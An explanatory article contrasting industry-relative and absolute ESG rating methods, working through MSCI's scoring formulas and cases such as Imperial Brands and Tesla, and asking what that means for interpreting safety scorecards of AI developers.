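# Relative and absolute scoring: what ESG ratings teach about grading AI developers on safety

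## What a rating compares a company with

An ESG rating is a score for how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. Specialist firms produce these scores and sell them mainly to investors. Many grade a company against others in its industry, so a cigarette maker or an oil company can earn a high mark. A few organisations now grade artificial intelligence (AI) developers on safety, and readers of those grades, like investors, have to work out what the grader compared the company with.

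In March 2021, the fund manager Aegon Asset Management publicly asked how anyone could rate a tobacco company as sustainable. Its analyst Euan Ker pointed out that the rating firm MSCI had given Imperial Brands, a British cigarette maker, an A, the third-highest of seven grades on a scale from AAA to CCC (Financial Investigator, *Aegon AM*, 2021). Ker's explanation was that raters look mostly at how a company operates and neglect what it sells.

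Portfolio Adviser carried a longer version of the same argument, which added that tobacco and coal are a strategic problem for the managers who have to sell them, so a rating that neglects the product serves investors badly even if they care only about returns. Aegon also had a commercial interest in the argument, because Ker's team picks mid-sized companies through its own research and gains when clients lose faith in off-the-shelf ratings.

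MSCI had made no mistake by its own rules. Four months earlier, MSCI (2020) had warned in its methodology that its assessments "are not absolute" and should be read relative to a company's industry peers. The A ranked Imperial against other tobacco companies. Imperial was not an unusual case. Robeco's *Do ESG ratings align with the values of large investors* (2022) reports that MSCI gives an average or better rating to more than half of the tobacco producers that large asset owners refuse to hold. ISS ESG, a competing rater, replied to Aegon within three weeks in *Can a tobacco firm really be sustainable?* (2021) that its own absolute method gave Imperial a C.

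### Financial risk and impact on the world

Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas borrowers usually pay for their own credit ratings. Pfaff and Utermarck (2026), in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, surveyed 14 investment firms that together manage about 28 trillion dollars. Thirteen of them buy ratings, scores or data from MSCI. Eight use outside ratings to comply with their clients' mandates, eight to engage with the companies they hold, and six to analyse credit and other risks. Only three use them to judge a company's effect on the world. Fourteen firms are too few to give precise percentages.

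The ratings also have direct financial consequences. Some lenders have tied the interest on a loan to the borrower's ESG rating, so that a better rating means a lower interest rate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing European Union fund rules so that a fund could qualify for a category called "ESG Basics" if its ESG rating beat the average of the market it invests in.

MSCI's *Climate Matters* describes two questions an investor might want a rating to answer. The first is about financial risk, or how well the company manages environmental, social and governance risks that could affect its own value. The second is about impact, or whether the company is good or bad for society and the environment, regardless of any effect on its shareholders. In the industry, a rating that covers only financial risk has "single materiality", and one that also covers impact has "double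 materiality".

MSCI designs its ratings to assess how ESG issues could affect a company's finances. MSCI (2024) defines ESG risks and opportunities as issues that may bring losses or benefits to the company. By that definition, a smoker's death matters to Imperial's rating only to the extent that it may cost Imperial money, for instance through a lawsuit or a new tax. MSCI acknowledges that a company's rating can improve while its emissions rise if climate change poses little financial risk to its industry.

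Many buyers want ESG ratings to assess impact as well as financial risk. Of the 14 firms that Pfaff and Utermarck surveyed, 12 thought ratings should do this, though most wanted raters to keep the two apart or at least to show which part of a score reflects which. In *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021), IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found little clarity about what the ratings were meant to measure. A European Union regulation now requires raters to disclose whether a rating covers financial risk, impact or both. It has applied since 2 July 2026, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a notice from the FMA, Austria's financial regulator.

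That disclosure would have resolved only half of the dispute over Imperial. A rater that measured only the harm cigarettes do could still give the least harmful cigarette maker an A if it compared cigarette makers only with each other.

### Marking on a curve and marking against a syllabus

Best-in-class scoring, also called relative scoring, grades a company by its position among its peers, usually companies in the same industry. Absolute scoring grades a company against a standard that does not change when its peers' results change.

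Best-in-class scoring is what teachers call marking on a curve. The University of Birmingham gives the example of a test on which the top 10% of students receive an A. If those students all score over 80 one year, and nobody scores over 75 the next, the share of As stays the same. Absolute scoring is like marking against a syllabus, where the teacher decides beforehand what a student must know for an A, so everyone may get one, or no one. This takes more work, because the teacher must also get the exam's difficulty right. An exam that is too hard or too easy does little damage on a curve, where only the order of the students counts, but it distorts every grade when the marks themselves count.

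The psychologist Robert Glaser gave the two methods their technical names in 1963. He wrote that norm-referenced measures depend on "a relative standard" and criterion-referenced measures on "an absolute standard of quality" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, *Limited aspects of reality*, 2013). James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, tells the history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each with earlier trainees. Ranking suited that job because the military had limited places and wanted the strongest applicants. In the late 1950s he took up a teaching method that brought nearly every student close to a perfect score. Ranking those students was pointless, so he proposed comparing each student with the material instead.

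Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the words on the test correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. The same score could put her at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile among other students, depending on how well they spell.

Glaser's difficulty arose because everyone did well. In a dangerous industry, the worry is that everyone does badly and one company still ranks first. Suppose that five companies score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 out of 100 on a fixed safety test, and that 60 is the lowest score a careful engineer would accept. A best-in-class rater gives its top grade to the company that scored 40. If all five then improve by 30 points, the ranking stays the same, although three of them now score at least 60.

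Popham, writing about educational tests, insists that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe how a score is interpreted, not the test itself. The same applies to company ratings. A rater can mark every company on a fixed scale, and a newspaper can still print the results as a league table.

The other refinement concerns the word "criterion", which many testers came to treat as another name for a pass mark. Popham rejects that usage, and Fulcher and Svalberg call it a corruption of the term. Glaser used it to mean what a person can do in real work, and choosing the pass mark is a separate decision. Fulcher and Svalberg give the example of testing future air traffic controllers. Testers may compare strong, borderline and weak candidates while designing the test, to find the minimum competence the job requires and to limit how many incompetent people pass. Comparing candidates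 with one another can therefore help testers set an absolute standard. But a fixed pass mark that isn't tied to the job's requirements gives no assurance that those who pass can direct aircraft safely.

ESG raters differ both in what they measure and in what they compare it with. The table summarizes Pfaff and Utermarck's descriptions of seven raters' methods.

| Rater | What the score covers | What the rater compares a company with |
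|---|---|---|
| MSCI | Financial risk and opportunity | Mainly industry peers; a fixed scale for governance |
| Bloomberg | Financial risk and opportunity | Mainly industry peers; a fixed scale for governance |
| LSEG | Performance as companies report it | Industry peers; for governance, companies in the same country |
| S&P Global | Risks, opportunities and impact | Industry peers |
| Morningstar Sustainalytics | Financial risk that the company has not managed | A fixed scale |
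| ISS | Financial risk and impact | A fixed scale |
| Sustainable Fitch | Impact, plus the quality of governance | A fixed scale |

The choices can produce very different grades for one company. In early 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs held an AA from MSCI, the second of seven steps, and a C- from ISS, the ninth of twelve. The comparison with peers may not explain the whole gap. LSEG and S&P Global both compare Goldman Sachs with its industry on a scale that runs to 100, but LSEG gave it 84 and S&P Global gave it 44.

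### Practice, risk and harm

An absolute standard for a company that creates danger could measure three main things. A chemical plant is the simplest example (the figures are invented).

- A practice standard lays down what the company must do. The plant must test every pressure valve once a year.
- A risk standard limits how much danger the company may create. The chance that an explosion kills someone outside the fence must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.
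- A harm standard concerns how much damage the company has caused. The plant must have killed none of its neighbours in the past twenty years.

A plant can pass one of these and fail another. It may test every valve on schedule and still exceed the risk limit because the reactor has a design fault that valve tests can't detect. The record of harm may not reveal the fault either. If the yearly chance of a fatal explosion is 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, the plant still has about an 82% chance of going twenty years without one (0.99^20). It would then pass on harm and practice while failing badly on risk. A plant well inside the limit could also have an explosion in its first year. Counts of harm are informative about frequent injuries but provide little information about the risk of rare disasters, which is a serious drawback if those are the main worry.

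Imperial Brands is a milder case of the same split. ISS ESG credited the company with doing more than its peers to prevent deforestation and manage its supply chain, but marked it down for doing too little about its products' effects on public health. A single letter grade cannot serve both a buyer who wants to know about tobacco farming and one who wants to know about lung disease, because they need different standards.

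### Grades for AI developers

Here, a scorecard is a published assessment that gives several AI developers comparable grades or scores on safety. Non-profit organisations publish the best-known ones, including SaferAI, a French group, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says its experts grade companies on "absolute performance standards", though it also reports which companies have moved up or down the ranking. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ranked first of nine companies overall. No company scored above C- on existential safety, which covers preparations against AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

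A top grade on such a scorecard could mean "safe enough" or only "safer than the others". A partial test is whether a company's grade would change if its rivals got better or worse while its own conduct stayed exactly the same. If it would, the grade is at least partly relative. If not, the scale is absolute, but a top grade means "safe enough" only if someone has picked a point on the scale, given reasons why a company at that point is safe enough, and made clear whether the point refers to practice, risk or harm. An A for good practice does not measure how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe.

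## How an ESG rater computes an industry-relative grade

MSCI publishes enough of its method for an outsider to follow the arithmetic from the first scores to the final letter. The formulas and limits below come from MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), the April edition for version 4.3 of its rating model. Version 5.0 replaced version 4.3 on 23 March 2026. The changes listed in MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) are mainly to the scoring of individual indicators. They don't include the formula that combines exposure and management or the way MSCI adjusts scores to an industry's range. MSCI's current definitions (2026) still describe grades such as A and BB "in comparison to global industry peers".

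In outline, MSCI scores a company on a few issues and takes a weighted average of the scores. It then works out where that average falls between the weakest and strongest companies in the industry, and converts that position into a letter grade.

### Choosing the issues

MSCI has a list of 33 "key issues", such as carbon emissions, water stress, and privacy and data security. Six concern governance and apply to every company. MSCI picks two to seven of the other 27 for each of 163 sub-industries.

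MSCI chooses which issues to grade an industry on by looking at how much damage the industry does. The rating is about financial risk, and MSCI uses damage to other people and the environment as a sign of where that risk lies. For health and safety, it looks at injuries and deaths. Underground coal mines, for example, have 0.45 deaths per 1,000 employees, and surface coal mines have 0.13. MSCI converts such figures into scores from 0 to 10 and ranks all the sub-industries on each issue. It typically proposes adding an issue to a sub-industry that scores at least 5.0 on average and is at or above the 80th percentile. It typically proposes dropping the issue if the average is 3.3 or less and the sub-industry is at or below the 70th percentile. Clients have 30 days each year to comment on the proposals.

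MSCI also adds issues for some individual companies. Disney is mainly a film and entertainment company, but it is also among the world's largest toy makers, so MSCI adds labour standards in the supply chain. In March 2024, about 21% of rated companies had such an extra issue.

### Exposure and management

For each environmental or social issue, MSCI gives a company two scores from 0 to 10. The exposure score measures how much risk the company's business carries, and the management score measures how well the company handles that risk.

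MSCI scores a company's exposure by averaging the scores of its lines of business, weighted by their share of sales, assets or operations. It may adjust the result for facts about the company, such as the size of its workforce, and can raise or lower it by up to 50% depending on where the company operates. A cigarette maker can't do much about its exposure without changing what it sells or where it operates.

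The management score covers a company's strategy, its programmes and its track record, and a 10 means best practice. MSCI then deducts up to 5 points for controversies. A very severe case that points to a structural problem costs the full 5 points, while an equally severe one that doesn't costs 3. (Version 5.0 revised these deductions.)

At this stage, MSCI already judges part of a company's track record against its industry. For injuries and deaths, version 4.3 gives a 10 to the best performance "in the industry context", a 0 to the worst, and a 3 to a company that publishes no injury figures. Version 5.0 introduced a standard way of scoring such figures based on their intensity and trend, but MSCI still makes some comparisons with peers. The new data that MSCI (2026) announced to clients in February include the weight it gives to a company's staff turnover relative to peers.

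One formula joins the two scores when the issue is a risk:

Key issue score = 7 − (max(exposure, 2) − management)

MSCI rounds the result to one decimal and keeps it between 0 and 10. A company needs one more point of management to offset each extra point of exposure. A company with a management score of 5 gets a 4 if its exposure is 8, but an 8 if its exposure is 4.

The formula counts any exposure below 2 as 2, so a company that faces almost no risk gets only a 5 if it does nothing to manage it. A company with an exposure of 10 can't score above 7, however well it manages its risk, because MSCI holds that some of that risk can't be removed.

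A few issues are opportunities, such as renewable energy, and have their own formula:

Key issue score = (0.5 + exposure/20) × management + (0.5 − exposure/20) × 5

Here exposure means how relevant the opportunity is to the company. At an exposure of 10, the score equals the management score. At an exposure of 0, the score can only range from 2.5 to 7.5, which limits how much a company can gain or lose from an opportunity that is barely relevant to it.

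### Governance on a universal scale

MSCI scores governance differently. Every company starts with a 10 and collects penalty points for failings in areas such as its board, executive pay, business ethics and tax:

Governance score = 10 − 10 × (penalty points / maximum points)

In MSCI's example, a company with 122.5 penalty points out of a maximum of 128 scores 0.4. The scale is the same for a bank and a cigarette maker. MSCI also applies one set of criteria worldwide to decide whether directors are independent. If a company doesn't disclose whether it can claw back executives' bonuses, MSCI assumes it can't.

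Until 2015, MSCI's corporate governance score ranked companies by decile against their peers, according to the company's model history. MSCI then switched to deducting points from a starting score of 10, and in 2020 it extended this method to all of governance, including ethics and tax.

Even here, MSCI makes some comparisons between companies. It judges a chief executive's pay against a peer group. It also set the maximum number of penalty points at the 99.5th percentile of all the companies it covered, so the worst-governed companies at the time of calibration determined how many points bring a score to zero. But that number is the same for every industry and doesn't change until MSCI recalibrates.

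### From the weighted average to the letter

Next, MSCI takes a weighted average of the governance score and the key issue scores. Governance counts for at least 33%, and each environmental or social issue typically counts for 5% to 30%. An issue gets the most weight if the industry contributes heavily to the problem and the risk is likely to materialize within two years. Such an issue counts three times as much as one to which the industry contributes little and whose risk is more than five years away. MSCI resets the issues and weights every year, according to its *ESG Industry Materiality Map*, which lists the issues for each industry.

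Up to this point most of the comparison with peers has been indirect. It becomes explicit in the following step, where MSCI converts the weighted average into an "industry-adjusted score":

Industry-adjusted score = 10 × (weighted average − industry minimum) / (industry maximum − industry minimum)

Any company at or above the industry maximum gets a 10, and any company at or below the minimum gets a 0. MSCI usually sets the minimum between the lowest average in the industry and the 5th percentile, and the maximum between the 95th percentile and the highest average. This keeps a single extreme company from stretching the range. MSCI treats tobacco as its own industry but groups software companies with IT consultancies, internet infrastructure firms and owners of data centre property.

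Finally, MSCI cuts the scale from 0 to 10 into seven equal bands.

| Letter | Industry-adjusted score | MSCI's label |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 8.571 to 10.0 | Leader |
| AA | 7.143 to 8.571 | Leader |
| A | 5.714 to 7.143 | Average |
| BBB | 4.286 to 5.714 | Average |
| BB | 2.857 to 4.286 | Average |
| B | 1.429 to 2.857 | Laggard |
| CCC | 0.0 to 1.429 | Laggard |

MSCI calls an A, such as the one Imperial Brands held, an average grade for the industry. Since March 2026, MSCI has also applied a small buffer around each limit between grades. In its example, an AAA company whose score slips to 8.57 keeps its AAA until the score falls below 8.471.

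To get the top grade, AAA, a company must also meet a minimum standard of governance and must not be directly involved in an ongoing controversy that MSCI classes as very severe. A high score elsewhere doesn't make up for failing either condition. In certain predefined cases, a committee can change a company's adjusted score before MSCI publishes the letter grade.

### A cigarette maker and a software company

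The numbers, issues and industry ranges in this example are invented. Both companies score 5 on governance and 5 on management of every issue. They differ only in how dangerous their business is. Governance has a weight of 50% and each of the two issues 25%.

| Step | Cigarette maker | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Issue with the higher exposure | Product safety: exposure 10, management 5, score 2.0 | Data security: exposure 6, management 5, score 6.0 |
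| Issue with the lower exposure | Supply chain labour: exposure 8, management 5, score 4.0 | Staff development: exposure 4, management 5, score 8.0 |
| Governance | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weighted average | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Industry minimum and maximum | 1.0 and 6.0 | 4.0 and 9.0 |
| Industry-adjusted score | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Letter | A | BB |

The cigarette maker gets a letter two grades higher than the software company's, even though its weighted average is two points lower. Its average is only 4.0 because the formula for key issues accounts for the danger of cigarettes. But its peers sell cigarettes too, so their averages are low for the same reason. Measuring the company against their range removes most of the effect of the exposure scores.

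The grade depends heavily on which industry's range the rater uses. The software company's 6.0 would become a 10 on the tobacco range, enough for an AAA if the company met the extra conditions. The cigarette maker's 4.0 would become a 0 on the software range, which is a CCC.

### When a whole industry gets worse

Suppose that every software company in the example gets worse and loses one point from its weighted average. The industry's range moves from 4.0–9.0 to 3.0–8.0, and the company's average falls from 6.0 to 5.0. Its adjusted score is still 10 × (5.0 − 3.0) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.0, so it keeps its BB. The same holds for any equal change, because the formula uses only differences between companies in the same industry.

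In practice, the range adjusts with a delay because MSCI holds the minimum and maximum fixed between reviews. Until the next reset, MSCI would score the software company's 5.0 against the old range, giving it a 2.0, which is a B. The company would return to BB once MSCI moved the range. MSCI reviews the ranges at least once a year, and sooner if an industry's mean or either end of its distribution has shifted by 0.2 or more, so a fall of a whole point would trigger a reset.

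MSCI intends much of this. One of its stated aims in choosing each minimum and maximum is to "minimize unidirectional changes" in ratings, so that most of an industry does not go up or down together. If a proposed range would produce far more upgrades than downgrades, or the reverse, MSCI may look for a better one, going as far as the 10th and 90th percentiles. A general improvement or decline in an industry therefore shows up in the letter ratings only briefly or partially.

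However, MSCI puts an absolute limit on this by not letting an industry's minimum rise above 4 or its maximum fall below 6. The invented tobacco industry's maximum is already 6.0, so if all its companies lost a point, the minimum would fall to 0.0 but the maximum wouldn't change. The cigarette maker's average of 3.0 would then give an adjusted score of 5.0, and its grade would drop from A to BBB. The limits also mean that no company can get an AAA in a sufficiently bad industry or a CCC in a sufficiently good one. Between those limits, you can't tell from a company's letter whether its industry is getting safer or more dangerous.

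### When peers join or leave

A company's letter can also change when other companies join or leave its group. Suppose MSCI starts rating some weak software companies, and the industry minimum drops from 4.0 to 3.0. The software company still has an average of 6.0, but its adjusted score rises to 5.0 and its letter rises from BB to BBB. The same would happen if several of the strongest companies left and the maximum fell from 9.0 to 8.0.

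MSCI describes this problem in much the same way. Newly covered companies often disclose little and score badly, which can lower the minimum and lead to upgrades for everyone else. In industries where this happens, MSCI leaves out companies with less than two years of ratings when it sets the minimum. It also holds the range fixed between reviews, so a peer's arrival or departure can affect a company's letter only at the next reset. The effect is likely to be larger in small industries, since one company in a group of 20 is 5% of the distribution.

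Resets are frequent. MSCI's model history records one for tobacco and four other industries in August 2023, one for 21 industries that October, and one for software and nine others in March 2025. It gives the dates but not the old and new values, so the public record doesn't reveal how many letters changed as a result. (The current values for an industry appear in the rating reports of its companies.)

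A company can also end up in a different group without doing anything. Version 5.0 moved makers of laboratory tools and services from the health care equipment industry into their own. MSCI labels a rating "re-initiate" when the company's previous grade came from a different set of peers, so readers at least know not to treat the change as an upgrade or downgrade.

Changes to the rating model can also move grades. MSCI simulated version 5.0 before introducing it, and 37% of companies received a new letter. It attributed about 26 of those percentage points to the new model and 11 to new data about the companies. MSCI points out that between 25% and 37% of companies change grade in a normal year. Still, someone who saw a company's letter change in March 2026 had good reason to check whether the company had done anything differently.

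### Why letters from two industries cannot be compared

A tobacco company's A and a software company's BB are positions in two separate distributions. The grades don't show how far apart those distributions are, so a reader can't tell from them which company carries more risk.

The weighted average is better for comparing companies across industries because it still reflects each company's exposure. But it combines different issues with different weights, so a 6.0 based on data security and staff development doesn't measure the same thing as a 6.0 based on product safety and farm labour. The governance scores are the easiest to compare across industries because MSCI uses one scale for every industry. MSCI sells a separate product, the ESG Industry Risk Intensity score, which assesses each industry's risk relative to all the others.

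The limitation carries over to investment funds. MSCI bases a fund's ESG rating on the weighted average of its holdings' ratings. A fund that held only the top-rated company in each of several dangerous industries could therefore score as well as one that avoided those industries.

### Picking the best of each sector for an index

Index providers use the same logic when they select companies by ESG score within each sector. The best-known case is the S&P 500 ESG Index, which S&P Dow Jones Indices builds from the large American companies in the S&P 500. The scores come from its parent company, S&P Global, not from MSCI. In 2022 S&P Dow Jones Indices first removed companies involved in certain products, including tobacco, controversial weapons and thermal coal, and those scoring in the bottom quarter of their industry group worldwide. It then picked the highest-scoring remaining companies in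 each industry group until it had about 75% of the group's market value.

The provider says the index is meant to favour companies that meet sustainability criteria while keeping each industry's weight close to its weight in the S&P 500. An investor can then buy the index without making a large bet for or against an industry such as energy. The ban on tobacco is an absolute rule that applies whatever a company's score, but the index had no such rule against oil and gas.

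In May 2022 the S&P 500 ESG Index dropped the electric car maker Tesla and kept the oil company ExxonMobil. Margaret Dorn, who was responsible for the provider's ESG indices in North America, explained the decision in a blog post, *The (Re)Balancing Act of the S&P 500 ESG Index*. She wrote that Tesla's score had stayed fairly stable over the year, but other car companies had moved ahead of it, leaving it in the bottom quarter of its industry group worldwide.

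Dorn also gave reasons specific to Tesla. The company had lost points for its low-carbon strategy and its codes of business conduct. S&P had also considered claims of racial discrimination and poor working conditions at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, and the company's handling of a federal investigation into deaths and injuries linked to its Autopilot driving system. Tesla's conduct therefore contributed to its low score. But the score had been fairly stable, and it was high enough for the index a year earlier. It no longer was because the rest of the industry had improved.

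S&P ranked ExxonMobil against other energy companies, not Tesla, and it scored well enough to stay in the index. S&P aims to include three quarters of each industry group's market value, so the index will include some large American oil companies unless most of them fall into the worst quarter of energy companies worldwide.

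## What industry-relative grades hide, and the case for them

Critics often blame industry-relative grading for faults that come from other parts of a rating. Imperial Brands got its A partly because MSCI rates financial risk and partly because it compares cigarette makers with each other. A rater could drop either practice and keep the other. Whether a criticism applies to industry-relative grading therefore depends on whether an absolute scale would solve the problem.

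### The harm of the product

The most familiar criticism is that the grade leaves out the harm the product does. The Global Ethical Finance Initiative discusses why S&P Global scored the tobacco company Philip Morris International higher than Tesla. Tobacco kills over 8 million people a year, including 1.2 million from other people's smoke. But Philip Morris discloses a lot about itself, does well on labour rights, and has lower emissions from curing tobacco than any of its peers. Tesla disclosed less than most companies and faced allegations of discrimination and union-busting.

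S&P Global compares companies with others in their own industry, so its two scores don't rank Philip Morris above Tesla. But Philip Morris could still score higher on a single fixed scale if that scale covered only disclosure, labour practices and governance. ISS ESG gave Imperial a C because its absolute scale also counted the effect of cigarettes on public health. The problem therefore comes mainly from what the rater measures. Comparison with peers makes it worse, because it removes most of a dangerous product's effect on a company's score even when the rater has counted it.

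Defenders can reply that an investor who objects to tobacco can refuse to hold it, then use the grades to choose among the remaining companies. The initiative points out that Quaker and Methodist pension funds excluded weapons makers long before ESG ratings were common. Exclusion works for investors willing to give up a whole industry, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much harm the oil companies in their pension do.

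### A letter that looks like a verdict

Bloomberg (2021), summarizing an investigation of MSCI, reported that an A gives investors the impression that a company probably does good in the world. MSCI uses the grade to mean only that the company is average for its industry. The letters look like those of credit ratings, which are meant to indicate a similar risk of default whatever the industry, so a reader who knows credit ratings has some reason to misread the ESG letters.

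It is unclear how many people make this mistake. Bloomberg's reporters gave their impression and did not survey readers. Professional investors may be fairly unlikely to make it, since few of those Pfaff and Utermarck surveyed use ratings to judge a company's effect on the world. People who see a letter grade on a fund's web page are probably more likely to. Ilango (2023) reported that MSCI was about to downgrade 31,000 funds because it had raised its requirements for an AA or AAA. The owners of those funds would have seen a lower grade even if their fund held the same companies as before.

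A rater could prevent much of the confusion by printing the peer group beside the letter grade, as in "A among tobacco companies". This would take almost no effort and leave the method unchanged, but readers still couldn't tell from the label how dangerous the peer group is.

### Upgrades while emissions rise

*The ESG Mirage*, a Bloomberg investigation by Simpson, Rathi and Kishan (2021), examined 155 upgrades that MSCI gave to S&P 500 companies between January 2020 and June 2021, and recorded MSCI's main reasons for each. According to Bloomberg, MSCI cited a cut in a company's absolute emissions as a key reason for only one of the upgrades. Environmental factors made up 26% of the reasons, and most of those concerned whether the company had enough water for its own operations. Other reasons included an annual employee survey, a business ethics policy and a recycling policy.

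Roblog's *The ESG Mirage* (2022) quotes the article's example of McDonald's. The company and its suppliers emitted 54 million tons of greenhouse gases in 2019, more than Portugal or Hungary, and about 7% more than four years earlier. MSCI still upgraded McDonald's in April 2021. A student blog at Wellesley College explains that MSCI gave the company credit for reducing waste and promoting recycling, and that the emissions didn't affect the rating because MSCI didn't see them as a risk or opportunity for the company.

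MSCI's defence is that its ratings are only meant to cover financial risk. The investigation also has some weaknesses:

- The reporters looked only at upgrades. MSCI may have downgraded other companies because of their emissions, and those cases would not be in the sample.
- Ilango writes that up to half of the companies in the sample owed their upgrade to changes in MSCI's method. These upgrades say little about what a company has to do to earn a better grade.
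- Bloomberg sells ESG ratings of its own, as its reporters disclosed.

The McDonald's upgrade doesn't show a fault in industry-relative grading, because MSCI had given the company's emissions no weight, so they would not have affected an absolute score either. But grading against peers can also lead to an upgrade for a company whose emissions are rising. If a rater did count emissions, and those of most restaurant chains rose by 7%, a chain that held its increase to 5% could be upgraded for it. Bloomberg's figures don't show how often this happens.

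### Why raters disagree

If ESG ratings measured something real, different raters should give a company similar grades. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon tested this in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), using 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv (now part of LSEG) and MSCI. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores always rise and fall together. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

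To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They averaged each rater's indicators within each category and estimated how much weight the rater gave that category. Their estimates explained between 79% (for MSCI) and 99% (for KLD) of the variation in the original ratings. They then divided the disagreement between each pair of raters into three parts.

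| Source of disagreement | What it means | Average share, all pairs | Average share, pairs with MSCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The raters score the same category differently | 56% | 36% |
| Scope | One rater covers a category that the other leaves out | 38% | 68% |
| Weight | The raters give the same category different importance | 6% | −4% |

(MSCI's share for weight is negative because differences in weight partly cancelled out differences in scope.)

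The large share for measurement means that raters' disagreements don't come only from different priorities. Raters disagreed even about simple facts, with a correlation of only 0.59 on whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive, which anyone can look up. Berg and colleagues also found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, and it might arise because each analyst covers whole companies and forms a general opinion of them. The exact split between scope, measurement and weight depends on the method. In an alternative calculation based on regressions, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

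The study doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from relative scoring. Relative scoring could account for some of the measurement share, since one rater may score a company's water use against its industry while another uses a fixed scale. But comparison with peers can hardly explain a disagreement about who chairs the board. The large scope share for MSCI comes mainly from its exposure scores, which no other rater in the study had.

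The study may also have missed the industry adjustment, the most explicitly relative part of MSCI's method. The MSCI scores in the full sample of 9,662 companies never went above 9.8 and had a standard deviation of only 1.19. By contrast, a chart of industry-adjusted scores that MSCI (2026) published for about 9,000 companies has spikes at exactly 0 and 10, because the formula cuts off scores at both ends. Berg and colleagues therefore probably used MSCI's weighted averages from before the adjustment. If so, the adjustment contributed nothing to the disagreement they measured, and MSCI's final letters might agree with other ratings either more or less closely than the study suggests.

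A better test would compare raters within a single industry. Converting scores to positions in an industry doesn't change the order of the companies within it, so if it were the main cause of disagreement, raters should largely agree on which cement maker is best. MSCI lists industry-relative scoring among the features that set its ratings apart, along with its focus on financial risk and the weight it gives to exposure, and cites the low correlation between its ratings and those of other raters as support.

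Raters can reasonably disagree about which issues to include and how to weight them, because investors care about different things. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings contain useful information, especially about stock returns. They also argue that forcing raters to use one standard would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

### Holding every sector

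The simplest argument for relative grades is that many investors intend to hold every sector. A fund that leaves out energy or materials will sometimes do much better or worse than the market, and many managers have promised clients that their returns will stay close to the market's. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) cites a survey of 509 managers of actively run share portfolios. The managers' most common reason for considering environmental and social performance when choosing shares was to comply with the fund's mandate, ahead of raising returns or reducing risk.

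An investor who has to own a cement maker wants to know which one to own. A coarse absolute grade won't help if it puts every cement maker in the bottom band, but a detailed absolute scale would. If one company emits 600 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement and another emits 900, the investor can see which is cleaner and how much both emit. The need to hold every sector is therefore a good reason to compare companies within sectors, but a weaker reason to publish only the result of that comparison.

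### Investing in companies that reform

A second argument is that a rating should reward companies for things they can change. A steelmaker can install a cleaner furnace but can't easily become a software company. If every steelmaker gets a bad grade whatever it does, the grade gives none of them a reason to buy the furnace.

Edmans and colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, one company in a harmful industry will keep doing some harm whatever it does. Its manager can make a reform that reduces the harm but costs the company money. The company also sells new shares to pay for an expansion, so a higher share price lets it grow more and do more harm. One large investor cares about both trading profits and harm, while many small investors care only about profits and dislike risk.

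The large investor moves first by announcing how many shares she will buy if the company reforms and how many if it doesn't. Under exclusion, she buys none in either case. The small investors must then hold all the shares, and because of the risk they will do so only at a low price. The company raises less money and grows less, but the manager has no reason to reform. Under a conditional strategy, she buys more shares if the company reforms. This rewards the manager by raising the share price, but it also helps a harmful company expand.

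The manager reforms only if the investor promises to buy a large enough extra stake. As a fraction of all the shares after the new issue, it must be at least:

Extra stake = c / (γσ² × [ω + (1 − ω)z])

Here c is the cost of the reform, γσ² is how heavily the small investors mark down the company for its risk, and ω, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much the manager cares about today's share price rather than the company's underlying value. z equals rq/(1 + q), where q is the number of new shares for each existing one and r is the return on each unit of money the company invests. The promise must be larger when the reform costs more, and can be smaller when the manager cares more about the share price.

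Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 4, γσ² = 10, ω = 0, q = 0.5 and r = 2, and that the company's existing assets are worth 16 on average. The investor then has to promise to buy 60% of the shares. The table assumes that each unit of business does one unit of harm before any reform.

| | Investor excludes the company | Investor buys 60% and the company reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | 12 | 16 |
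| Money raised for expansion | 6 | 8 |
| Size of the business | 28 | 32 |
| Harm, if reform cuts it by 30% per unit | 28 | 22.4 |
| Harm, if reform cuts it by 10% per unit | 28 | 28.8 |

In this example, the conditional strategy does less harm if the reform reduces harm per unit by more than 12.5%. In general, the investor uses the conditional strategy when the reform is effective enough, and otherwise doesn't try to induce the reform. Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit makers of controversial weapons, whose products are hard to make less harmful, while conditional investment may suit fossil fuel companies, which can develop clean energy.

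An investor who cares more about profit is more willing to use the conditional strategy if inducing the reform takes less than half the shares, because buying them also earns her money. If it takes half or more, a moderate interest in profit still helps, but a very strong one makes her buy too few shares to persuade the manager.

The investor also has to keep her promise. Once the company has reformed, an investor who cares only about harm would rather not buy the shares, because buying them helps the company grow. The manager can foresee this and won't reform. In another version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues assume that the investor can never commit to future trades, and find that reform happens only if her concern for society is neither too weak nor too strong. Better information about reform makes reform easier to reward in the 2024 version, but in the other version it can backfire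 because the share price reflects the cost of reform more fully.

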